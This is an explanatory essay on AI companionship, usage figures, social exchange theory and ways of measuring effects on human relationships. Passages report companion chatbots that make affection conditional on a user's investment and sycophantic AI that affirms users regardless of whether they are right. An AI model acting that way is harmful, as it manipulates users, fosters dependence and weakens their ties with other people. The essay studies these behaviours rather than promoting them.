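# AI companionship without reciprocity: effects on human relationships and what training for satisfaction leaves out

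## What AI companionship asks of its users

AI companionship is the use of conversational AI systems for company, comfort or talk about one's personal life. It began with Eliza, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. People confided in it and believed it understood them, as Chen and Hiniker recount in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026). Today's chatbots run on large language models, which can converse fluently on almost any subject, and they reach far more people. The company behind Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Researchers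 disagree about how these systems affect relationships between people.

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister late one evening and wants to tell a friend about it. He may be asleep, busy, or having a bad week himself, so she has to decide whether the quarrel is worth a call. If he picks up, he may tell her she was unfair, misunderstand what upset her, or find her tiring. He has met the sister and may like her. He will probably want to talk about his own day too, and she ought to listen. When he has a quarrel of his own some weeks later, she will owe him the same time and attention.

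Then she types the same story into a chatbot. A reply arrives within seconds, at any hour. The chatbot has no day of its own for her to hear about, and she need not fear looking foolish or owe it anything next month. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same difficulties in confiding in people, such as friends being unavailable, the risk of judgement and the fear of burdening someone. It argues that the absence of these difficulties makes it easy to slide into confiding in AI. Unlike the friend, the chatbot has no information about the sister beyond what the woman types. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, treats this as a practical problem in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), because a model with only one side of a story has more trouble staying neutral.

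Some AI companions do make demands of their users. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to need them and made affection conditional on the user's investment. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. *Frictionless Love* (2026) describes AI companions as simulating reciprocity, which blurs the line between a one-sided bond and a mutual one. A user who spends an evening reassuring such a character does some of the work of looking after a friend without any friend benefiting.

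### Terms, and how assistants learn to reply

Reciprocity is the exchange of attention, help and disclosure between two parties who each have needs. The exchange can take place over separate conversations. A woman may call a friend late at night and talk only about a quarrel she has had, but the friendship is still reciprocal if she takes his call later.

A companion app is designed for ongoing social or romantic conversation with an AI character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples, and Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* adds Candy.AI and Nomi.AI. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, handles many tasks, and some people also turn to it for emotional support. The two categories overlap, and *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report written after a workshop that Stanford and Anthropic organised, calls companionship "a mode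 of use, not only a product category".

Affective use is the use of any chatbot for emotional support, companionship or personal disclosure. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic studied a similar but slightly wider category, which includes coaching and advice about other people as well as counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Most of the conversations in that category were advice and coaching, so affective use is not mainly romantic, at least for assistants.

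Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it further towards replies that count as good (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). Much of the second stage relies on human ratings, often through another model trained to grade replies as people would. Training for satisfaction means adjusting a model towards what users or raters prefer at the time they read a reply. The ratings typically cover brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people use the product for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) treats this mismatch as a reason for concern.

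### How many people, and how many messages

Estimates of how many adults use AI for companionship or emotional support run from 4% to about a third, mostly because pollsters ask about different things. The low figure comes from a February 2026 survey of US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, in which 4% said they ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of all adults use chatbots, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, so roughly one chatbot user in five has sought emotional support or advice from one. The share is higher among adults under 30, one in five of whom say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

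Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives a much higher number. It found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend. The 27% covers a broad range of uses, including entertainment, relationship advice, romantic chats and company when alone, Newsday reported.

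The British figures are the most useful because Kirk and colleagues asked how often people turn to AI for company, social contact or emotional support. Of 2,028 adults in a sample that matched the census, 33% had done so at least once in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most users turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), while 5% used AI designed for companionship. Studies that cover only companion apps will therefore miss most of this use.

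Estimates vary even more among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. For US teenagers, Davidson (2026), in *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cites a 2025 finding that 72% had tried AI companions and 52% used them at least a few times a month. Another survey of US teenagers, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, found that 13% used generative AI for emotional support. These figures may not conflict, since a teenager can regularly use a companion for other reasons, such as trading jokes with a cartoon character, without seeking emotional support from it.

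RAND, a research institute, found that the share of adolescents and young adults who ask chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. The increase is easier to interpret than either percentage alone.

Companionship and relationships account for a small share of recorded ChatGPT and Claude use. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of them, and games and role play another 0.4%. Anthropic's 2025 analysis started from some 4.5 million Claude conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, with companionship and roleplay together under 0.5%. Its later study, of conversations from March and April 2026,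 used a different category: requests for guidance on what to do in one's own life. These made up about 6% of conversations, and 12% of these requests concerned relationships, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations.

A tenth or a third of people can do something that makes up only two or three messages in a hundred, mostly because surveys count people rather than messages. A survey counts someone who has had one such conversation in a year, while a message count includes that conversation alongside every request for a recipe, an email or a line of code. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At 1.9%, some 340 million of those would be about relationships and personal reflection. If one user in ten had sent them all, each would have sent about five a week, which is hardly negligible.

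A share of messages doesn't show whether many people each confide a little or a few confide every night. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that affective conversations appear to be concentrated among more engaged users, and in the British sample heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from it. Anthropic acknowledged that its 2025 analysis did not look at individual users and so provided little evidence about dependence.

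The message counts also miss some affective use. Shi and colleagues give the example of someone who reveals guilt while asking for help drafting an apology after a fight with a partner. The classifier for ChatGPT assigns each message a single topic, so that request could easily be counted as writing. Anthropic excluded content-creation tasks before counting. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18, and people may well delete their more personal exchanges. Neither company's data covers the companion apps, which are built for this kind of conversation.

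A third kind of estimate, a widely cited 2025 ranking, causes confusion in the other direction by putting therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. Its examples were collected by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, so it is better evidence of what people post about than of how they use AI. Chatterji and colleagues think the result is unrepresentative.

For human relationships, the share of people who use chatbots for companionship matters more than the share of messages, because it sets an upper limit on how many people could be affected. But neither share measures how often people turn to a chatbot instead of a friend. If the woman with the quarrel used to take ten troubles a year to friends, and now takes six to them and four to a chatbot, the chatbot's logs show only those four. The logs would look the same if she would otherwise have kept those four to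 herself.

### What might change

On the hopeful view, a chatbot adds support where there was little or none. It is available at any hour, and it lets people say things they would be ashamed to tell someone they know. People can also use it to practice communicating, and some of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed about their AI romances thought they had improved. The case is strongest for people with nobody else. In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, a small US survey from September 2025, 17% of those who had used AI for emotional support said they would have no one to talk to without it. Sara Megan Kay, who has a Replika husband, told Axios "We're lonely, not stupid," defending users' ability to make an informed choice.

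For the other 74% in the Verasight survey, who do have a friend, relative or professional to talk to, the worry is that a chatbot may replace a call to that person. Davidson reports the concern that users may lose, or never develop, the skills that reciprocal human relationships require. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) goes further and describes a scenario in which AI companions are so good that relationships with people come to seem inferior or needlessly burdensome. Anthropic raised a milder concern about its own product, whose "endless empathy" might accustom people to unconditional support that human relationships rarely provide. In a June 2026 survey, 39% of Americans said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*.

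Much of this disagreement comes from treating several outcomes as one. Whether AI support changes how much people invest in each other is at least four separate questions, and the same person could answer each differently.

- Do people spend less time with others, or turn to them less often? Displacement is the replacement of time or requests that would have gone to other people. An hour with a chatbot displaces nothing if the alternative was an hour alone, and in that case it may be social compensation, the use of technology to make up for contact a person already lacks.
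- Do people expect more of others? The woman might see her friend exactly as often as before and like it less, because he now seems slow to reply and quick to judge. Theories of social exchange, which explain satisfaction by comparing what a relationship gives with what a person has come to expect, make this a natural thing to look for.
- Do people lose practice in giving support? This one is easy to overlook, since part of the loss falls on someone who never touched the chatbot. The friend who gets no call has no chance to help, and the woman, owing him nothing, may have less occasion to help him later. They could still meet every week for dinner.
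- Do people feel lonelier? Loneliness is a feeling, and it can move separately from the amount of company a person has. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, and its researchers said they could not tell whether the loneliness had led to the AI use or followed from it.

Finding that AI companionship reduces loneliness would not settle the other three questions. The woman may go to bed comforted, which is worth something, but because she feels better, she may never call her friend.

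## What theories of social exchange predict

Social exchange theory treats a conversation, a favour or a friendship as a trade in which each side gives something the other values. Sociologists and psychologists developed its main ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s, and asked what happens to a relationship when someone finds a better alternative. A chatbot that is available at any hour and requires nothing in return may be such an alternative.

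### Giving, owing and trusting

Homans (1958), in *Social Behavior as Exchange*, began with a pigeon that pecks a target for corn. It pecks more when hungry and less when full or tired. Homans thought much the same held for two people who reward each other with approval or advice. The more of something a person has recently received, the less they value more of it. People seek profit, meaning reward minus cost, and Homans took from economics the idea that the cost of doing one thing is the value of the alternative given up.

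Both ideas apply to the woman who has quarrelled with her sister. If a chatbot has comforted her by eleven o'clock, she wants less comfort from her friend at midnight. The chatbot also raises the cost, as Homans defines it, of calling her friend, even though he has not changed, because she now gives up an easy alternative to call him.

Homans' best example comes from an office that the sociologist Peter Blau had studied. Sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency wrote reports on whether firms were obeying the law, and they often needed advice. Asking the supervisor exposed their ignorance to the man who rated their work, so they asked each other. An expert who helped a colleague gained prestige but lost working time. The agent who asked got a better report but had to admit that he couldn't manage alone. Each further request hurt more, so the weaker agents went to the experts less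 often than they needed to. Instead, they tended to pair off with colleagues of similar ability, who gave worse advice but whom they could help in turn.

By Homans' logic, these agents would have asked a chatbot far more questions than they dared ask anyone in the office, and their reports might have improved. They would also have had less reason to form the pairs in which the weaker agents found liking as well as help.

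*Exchange and Power in Social Life* (Blau, 1964) separates social exchange from economic exchange. A buyer and a seller agree on a price. A dinner guest also owes the host something, but the host can't bargain over what it is or force the guest to provide it, so the host has to trust the guest. Blau thought such trust usually grows out of small favours. If a worker helps a colleague a few times, at little risk, and the colleague returns the help, both can risk more.

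If Blau was right, small requests matter more than they seem to. Asking a new colleague how to word an awkward email hardly counts as emotional support, but it can lead to larger favours. People can easily ask a chatbot instead, and a study that asks only about heart-to-heart talks would miss the loss of these small requests.

Blau's account also suggests that AI will replace some kinds of help sooner than others. A share in a company is worth the same whichever broker sells it, but the value of a loved one's support depends entirely on who gives it. Advice falls in between, because people care both how good it is and who gives it. Blau noted that they would rather consult a friendly colleague than a better expert they hardly know, partly for the jokes and the chat. A chatbot may be enough when the woman wants help wording an apology to her sister, but it probably matters who answers when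 she wants to know that somebody is on her side.

Gouldner (1960), in *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish translation of his essay, proposed that every society has a moral rule that people should, at minimum, help those who have helped them and not harm them. How much a person owes depends partly on how badly they needed the help and how much the giver could spare. Since a chatbot gives up nothing by replying, its comfort creates almost no debt by the second measure.

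Gouldner thought unpaid debts help hold people together, even though owing nothing is pleasant. While a favour is outstanding, the creditor has a reason to stay in touch and the debtor has a duty to keep the peace. He described a gift custom in Pakistan and parts of India in which a wedding hostess gives departing guests sweets. She tells each guest that five of the sweets repay what she owed, then adds a few more and says these are her own. The guest must later return those with something extra, so the two are never quite even.

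Blau and Gouldner disagreed about why people return favours. Blau thought they do it mainly to keep receiving help, and that the moral rule only reinforces this motive. If he was right, a woman who no longer needs her friend to listen because she has an AI has lost her main reason to listen to him. Gouldner thought people also return favours because they have come to believe they should. If so, she would still return the favours she owed him, and the friendship would weaken more slowly, as she accepted fewer new ones.

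Gouldner also pointed out that the norm of reciprocity may lead people to form ties mainly with those who can repay them, and that it cannot fully apply to children, old people or people with disabilities. People who are neglected because they cannot repay others have the most to gain from help that requires no return.

### Satisfaction and commitment

In *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley separated the question of whether a person is happy in a relationship from the question of whether she will stay in it. Griffin's textbook chapter, *Social Exchange Theory of John Thibaut & Harold Kelley*, uses wages to explain the first. Someone who expects $8 an hour is pleased to get $9 and feels exploited at $7. The $8 is her comparison level, the standard against which she judges what she gets. Experience sets this standard, especially if it is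 recent and striking, so a run of good outcomes makes people harder to please.

Whether a person stays in a relationship depends on their comparison level for alternatives, the best outcome they believe they could get elsewhere. A contented clerk may leave for a better job, and a wife may stay in a loveless marriage because she expects to be worse off if she leaves.

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult added a third influence, investment, and wrote the relations as equations. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, gives them in this form:

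satisfaction = (rewards − costs) − comparison level

commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investment

Investment is whatever a person has put into a relationship and would lose by leaving it. It includes time, shared memories, mutual friends and self-disclosure, so telling a secret to a chatbot instead of a friend means investing less in the friendship. Rusbult counted other partners, time with friends and relatives, and being alone as alternatives to a relationship, and an AI companion can be counted the same way.

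### A friend and a chatbot in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that talking to her friend gives the woman a reward of 7 at a cost of 3, for an outcome of 4. Her comparison level is 2, and her best alternative, an evening alone, is worth 1. Now add an AI that comforts her less than her friend does, for a reward of 5, but at a cost of only 0.5, for an outcome of 4.5.

The AI could change her best alternative, her comparison level or both. Taking one change at a time gives these results:

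| | Before the AI | Only the alternative rises to 4.5 | Only the comparison level rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome with the friend | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Comparison level | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best alternative | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the friend | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Friend's lead over the alternative | 3 | −0.5 | 3 |

If the alternative improves and nothing else changes, she likes her friend as much as before, so a survey of her satisfaction with the friendship would find no change. But the chatbot is now a slightly better choice, and her commitment to the friendship depends on her investment in it, which must be worth more than 0.5 to outweigh the chatbot's advantage.

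If her comparison level rises and nothing else changes, she is half as satisfied with him but has no more reason to leave than before. She keeps calling but enjoys it less. She would become dissatisfied with the friendship only if her comparison level passed 4.

Commitment holds steady here, even though Rusbult's second equation includes satisfaction, because *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations* (Rusbult, 1980) subtracts the comparison level from the alternative as well. Someone with higher standards rates the friend and the evening alone lower by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 3. This assumes that she applies one standard to everything. If the chatbot teaches her to expect endless patience from friends in particular, she rates only the friend lower, and her commitment also falls by 1.

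The AI comes out ahead in the example only because its costs are lower. If she gives costs 80% of the weight she gives rewards, the friend and the chatbot tie at 4.6, and if she gives them any less, the friend scores higher. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how much people mind the costs of their relationships.

### What Rusbult found

Rusbult's evidence on costs is mixed. In an experiment for the 1980 paper, 171 students read a story about someone whose partner had moved away and who could date someone else. Rusbult varied how attractive the other person was, how long the couple had been together and how far the partner had moved, which represented the cost. An attractive alternative reduced commitment and left satisfaction unchanged, as in the middle column of the example. Students who imagined a partner 1,000 miles away were less satisfied than those who imagined one 60 miles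 away, but their commitment was not clearly lower. In a survey of 111 students about their own romances, costs again added little to the prediction of commitment.

In the 1983 study, Rusbult followed 34 students in new relationships for seven months, giving them a questionnaire every 17 days. Satisfaction rose with rewards, but costs made no significant difference to it in the sample as a whole. Commitment rose with satisfaction and investment and fell when alternatives improved. Higher costs went with greater commitment among the men and among students whose relationships lasted. Rusbult also replaced the separate ratings of rewards and costs with a single score, rewards minus costs, as the formula implies. The single score accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 88% for the separate ratings.

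If people hardly mind costs, a companion whose main advantage is having none should be less of a rival than the example suggests. But higher costs did lower satisfaction in the second half of the seven months, and the 1980 paper reports that costs predicted commitment in friendships and business relationships. Rusbult suggested that people in love may be reluctant to admit that costs matter. The woman is calling a friend, so the friendship result is the better guide to what she'll do.

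There is less evidence for the comparison level. Rusbult did not measure it in either paper, because most people cannot separate what they get from what they expect. But she noted that satisfaction changes when experimenters manipulate the comparison level. Schaefer and Kornienko observe in *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* that research on exchange has focused almost exclusively on alternatives. The worry that AI will make people less satisfied with their friends therefore depends on one of the less tested parts of the theory.

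Commitment may also affect how people see their alternatives. Johnson and Rusbult reported in 1989 that people committed to a partner played down the appeal of attractive others. Someone devoted to her friends might likewise rate a chatbot's company lower than a less attached user would. If so, strong friendships give people some protection against replacing friends with a chatbot, and a correlation between AI use and weak friendships would not show which caused the other.

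In the 1983 study, five students ended their relationships after months in which their investment fell and their alternatives improved. Four others, whose partners left them, had kept investing about as much as the students whose relationships lasted. Four people are too few to establish much, but a friend who no longer gets the late calls may be in a similar position, counting on a friendship from which the other person is slowly withdrawing.

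### Friends who don't keep score

Many people will feel that none of this sounds like friendship. The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills made that objection precise in *Interpersonal Attraction in Exchange and Communal Relationships* (1979), which distinguishes exchange relationships, in which people give in order to be repaid, from communal ones, in which they give because the other person needs something. Relationships with friends and family are mostly communal.

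In one of their experiments, men helped a woman with a task, and she either repaid the help or simply thanked them. Repayment made the men like her more when she seemed to be married and in no need of new friends, but less when she seemed to be single and keen to meet people, presumably because prompt repayment is how people treat strangers. Clark later found that friends working on a joint task were less likely than strangers to use pens of different colours, which would have shown how much each had done.

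This weakens the prediction that the woman will give her friend less because she owes him less. In a communal friendship, she takes his call because he is upset, regardless of what he did for her last month.

Other predictions still hold. A friend can respond only to needs he knows about, and if she discusses her quarrels with a chatbot instead, she will seem fine to him. Ringing someone who has to be up at six is no easier when she is fond of him, so effort can still decide whom she turns to. People do keep rough accounts with neighbours, colleagues and new acquaintances, and Blau's description of how trust grows still fits those relationships. The objection therefore mainly means that the theory's predictions about debt apply to weaker ties rather than close friendships. Homans, reinterpreting another researcher's experiment on changes of opinion, suggested that people change their behaviour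 most where their profit is smallest. If so, weaker ties should again be the most affected, because friendships that are barely worth the trouble would suffer first.

Another objection is that people don't have to choose between a friend and a chatbot. Rusbult's students were deciding whether to stay with a partner, but the woman can keep both her friend and her AI for years, so whether she leaves him is the wrong thing to predict. Still, she can't spend the same hour on both, and once she has talked through a quarrel with the AI, she may not need to tell her friend about it.

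The model still works if it applies to each request separately, and its predictions then vary from night to night. At one in the morning, the cost of calling her friend might be 6, which leaves an outcome of 1, far below the chatbot's. If her father has died, talking to her friend might be worth 10, far more than talking to the chatbot. The friendship lasts, but she takes fewer of her small troubles to him.

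Using the chatbot can also lead her to call her friend more often. Suppose it helps her work out what she wants to say, which cuts the cost of calling him from 3 to 2. Her outcome from calling him rises to 5, which beats the AI's 4.5. Exchange theory is therefore compatible with AI reducing or increasing contact between friends, depending on which of the numbers it changes.

### What the exchange accounts miss

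Counting the time and attention a person gives as a cost overlooks what she may gain by giving it. Blau's agents enjoyed being consulted, and one told him it was flattering, but the theory treats this pleasure as what they got in exchange for their trouble. The benefits may go further. Brown and colleagues, in *Providing Social Support May Be More Beneficial Than Receiving It* (2003), followed 423 older married couples for five years. Those who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die during that time. Receiving support made no difference to mortality once the researchers took giving into account. Healthier people find it easier to help others, and although the researchers adjusted for health at the start, this kind of study can't fully rule out that explanation.

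If giving does benefit the giver, the example wrongly counts some benefits as costs. Part of the cost of 3 assigned to the friend is having to hear about his day, and some of that may be good for her. A chatbot that spares her this would also take away the benefit. Her calculation also leaves out what the friend loses when she doesn't call.

Thibaut and Kelley later accounted for such concerns by assuming that people can treat another person's gains as their own. If the woman assigns a value of 1 to her friend's pleasure at being asked, his outcome rises to 5 and she calls him. Griffin asks whether such adjustments are testable refinements or attempts to rescue a faulty theory. The suspicion is fair, because a theory that can add a term for every surprising choice cannot be proved wrong.

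In a 2013 experiment by Sprecher and colleagues, pairs of strangers who took turns asking and answering personal questions liked each other more than pairs in which one person did all the asking and the other all the answering. The difference remained after the second group had swapped roles, so taking turns seems to matter in addition to the amount of disclosure. A chatbot can ask a user excellent questions, but it has no bad week of its own to describe in return, unless its developers have it make one up.

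Psychologists who study intimacy also stress perceived responsiveness, the sense that another person understands, values and cares about you. In diary studies that Laurenceau and colleagues published in 1998, people felt closer after conversations in which both sides had disclosed something, partly because the other person had seemed responsive. Chatbots may seem responsive too, since they are good at giving attentive replies. In exchange theory, those replies would simply be a large reward. But when a tired friend stays on the phone for an hour, it is evidence that the caller matters to him, whereas a chatbot's patience isn't evidence that the user matters to it, because it would be as patient with anyone.

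The psychologist John Cacioppo argued that loneliness works like hunger or thirst, as an unpleasant feeling that evolved to make people repair their ties with others. On that view, someone who gets comfort from a chatbot may feel less need to call anyone. But Cacioppo also found that lonely people become alert to signs of rejection, which can make them withdraw. A little relief might then make other people easier to approach. His account allows for both effects but doesn't predict which is more common.

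### Four rival predictions

These theories predict four effects of AI support on a person's relationships. The first is displacement, in which people turn to others less when AI offers a better alternative. Homans' point that people seek less of what they have just had also predicts this. The second is social compensation, in which AI provides support that a person's relationships do not. This is most likely among people who have nobody to ask or cannot return what they are given. The third is rehearsal, in which practising with an AI makes it easier to talk to people. The fourth is raised expectations, in which AI support raises a person's comparison level, the standard by which they judge their relationships.

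More than one of these predictions can hold, even for the same person. A shy man might spend his first month with a chatbot practicing how to talk to people, and by the sixth month prefer talking to the chatbot.

Displacement harms friendships by reducing contact, and raised expectations harm them by reducing satisfaction, so a study that measures only contact or only satisfaction will miss one of these effects.

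Displacement and social compensation are harder to tell apart because chatbot logs don't show what the user would otherwise have done. The most direct test is to take the chatbot away from randomly chosen users and see whether they turn back to other people.

| Prediction | What the AI changes | Requests made to other people | Satisfaction with other people | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
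| Displacement | The best alternative improves | Fall | Little change at first | Users who lose the AI do not turn back to people |
| Social compensation | Support appears where there was none | Little change | Little change | Users had people to turn to, and turned to them less after starting |
| Rehearsal | Talking to people costs less effort | Rise | Steady or higher | Users practise, but confide in people no more often and no more easily |
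| Raised expectations | The comparison level rises | Little change at first | Falls | Users judge the same behaviour by a friend as kindly as before |

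## How to measure investment in human relationships

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has used a chatbot for six months, and a researcher wants to know whether she invests less in her friend as a result. The researcher could count the hours she spends with the friend, ask how much she enjoys them, or find out whom she last asked for advice. She could easily score the same as before on one of these measures and lower on another, so the result depends heavily on which one the researcher chooses.

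### What researchers count

The most obvious measure is time spent with other people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users how much time they spent with others in person. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a while, and asked them on most days how long they had socialised and with how many people. The number of people can change when the hours barely do, because one of Blau's small favours, such as answering a colleague's two-minute question, adds a person to the day's count but hardly any time.

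Neither number measures whether people enjoy the company. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked about both time and satisfaction. Some participants spent three weeks discussing personal problems with a sycophantic AI, one that affirms users' views whether or not they are right. They spent as much time with others as participants who had used a neutral AI, but were less satisfied with their social lives.

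The same team asked participants each week how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the AI and to close friends or family. This measures displacement more directly than hours do, but the gap between the two answers can shrink simply because people have come to like the AI more. Counting the requests participants actually made to friends would settle whether they were turning to them less. In another experiment, participants named someone they would normally confide in, talked to an AI, and then estimated how much effort it would take to make that person understand. Exchange theory treats this expected effort as a reason not to call. Researchers would still have to check whether people who expect more effort make fewer calls.

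Measures of willingness to repair a quarrel have the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But the woman's sister would care more about whether the woman rang her, and researchers could ask about that a week later.

### Why loneliness scales disagree

The best-known measure of loneliness, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, has 20 items scored from 1 to 4, for a total of 20 to 80. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used a version with statements such as "I have nobody to talk to" and "No one really knows me well". A shorter version measures only how often people feel left out, feel isolated and lack companionship.

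The Lubben Social Network Scale measures a person's social contacts. Its six-item form has three questions about family and three about friends, such as how many friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month. Scores run from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 suggests isolation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Character.AI users, adapted the scale into two questions about how many relatives and friends users could talk to about private matters. Other researchers ask a single question, such as "How often do you feel lonely?"

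If a chatbot comforts the woman every night, her UCLA score may improve. Her Lubben score will probably stay the same, because she could still talk to her friend about private matters, even if she no longer does. Neither score would show that she has stopped calling him. The designers of the UCLA items also had no reason to foresee that someone who chats with Replika every evening might honestly say she has somebody to talk to, which would improve her score without any change in her relationships with people.

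Two measures of loneliness can pick out different people. In *Single-item versus scale*, Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared the three-item UCLA scale with a single direct question in 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. Each measure classed about a quarter of them as lonely, but 19% of the sample were lonely by one measure and not the other. Stigma may be one reason. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) reports that men report less loneliness than women when a question mentions loneliness, and that the difference disappears or reverses when it doesn't.

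Answers to a single question also depend more on how someone feels that day than scores on a longer scale do. Mund and colleagues cite research in which passing states accounted for about half the variation in single-item scores, compared with a quarter for a six-item scale. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* attributes the difference to social connection being more stable. A sensitive question may detect a change early, but it also picks up more noise, so when a result appears on only one measure, it helps to check whether the researchers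 chose that measure before they saw the data. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

### Support given to others

None of these scales measures what the woman does for her friend. *We Feel Good* explains that psychologists distinguish between the support people receive, the support they provide and the support they believe they could get if they needed it. Reciprocity involves both providing and receiving support, but according to *Bridging and bonding*, decades of research have concentrated on the people who receive it.

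Studies of AI use have the same gap. Guingrich and Graziano gave participants the 20 UCLA items and 18 more on social health, none about whether they had helped anybody. Zhang and colleagues asked users whether there were people who gave them support and encouragement, but not whether they gave any to others. Zhao and colleagues' secondary outcomes include support available to the participant, satisfaction with social life and frequency of contact, but the paper lists no measure of support given. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that sycophantic AI affects how people support others, but leave it to future work.

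The closest thing to a measurement comes from a trial in which first-year students texted either a chatbot or another student. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to reciprocate when texting a person. This result covers only conversations the researchers arranged, so it doesn't show whether the students did more or less for their existing friends.

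Researchers could easily ask people how many others came to them with a problem last week and how long they spent helping. They could also ask the friends who sought help, who would know whether the person took their call. Researchers already ask friends and partners to rate people's loneliness. In one study that Mund and colleagues cite, people's ratings of their own loneliness correlated at 0.37 with their friends' ratings of it and at 0.66 with their partners'. Friends would presumably report help they had received more accurately than they judge someone else's feelings.

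### What each design can establish

A one-time survey, such as *The Rise of AI Companions*, can show that heavy chatbot users have fewer people to confide in, but not whether they lost confidants after they started using chatbots or turned to chatbots because they already had few.

Surveying the same people more than once helps to establish whether heavy chatbot use or the loss of friends came first. If two users begin with the same number of friends and the one who uses a chatbot more has fewer a year later, displacement becomes more plausible. But a divorce or a move could also lead someone to lose friends and turn to a chatbot. Researchers also have to include every measure in each survey. Zhang and colleagues surveyed users about twelve months apart but asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so their evidence on that point is little better than that of a one-time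 survey.

Random assignment helps separate a chatbot's effects from those of a divorce or a move, because chance spreads people going through either across both groups. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. A large enough difference between the groups at the end would have been good evidence that the chatbot caused it. But the participants were following instructions, so we may learn little from them about someone who chose a companion and has talked to it every night for two years.

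A deactivation experiment, which randomly assigns existing users to stop for a time, tests displacement more directly, but it has its own limitations. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most attached users. They also blocked all use of AI assistants, so participants lost help with recipes and work as well as any companionship. And stopping may not reverse the effects of starting, since a friendship that faded over a year may not recover in two weeks.

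### Compared with what

A trial without a comparison group can mislead even when it is large. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and ended up slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. All of them used the chatbot, so both changes might have happened without it.

Comparing a chatbot with no activity can't show whether its replies help. People who use a chatbot also set aside time each day and put their feelings into words, and either might help. Journaling includes both, so comparing a chatbot with journaling isolates the effect of getting a reply. In the UBC trial, which followed 296 students for two weeks, the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a one-sentence daily journal did. Only texting another student reduced it. Comparing the chatbot only with journaling would have made it look harmless and missed that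 it helped less than texting a stranger.

AI companionship is fairly compared with whatever the user would do without it, which may be writing in a journal for a man with nobody to call but is talking to a friend for a woman who has one.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral versions of the same model. This let them isolate the effect of affirmation, but the comparison can't show whether using AI is better or worse than not using it. Their neutral version may also differ from the assistants people normally use, because they added a second step to strip validating language from its replies.

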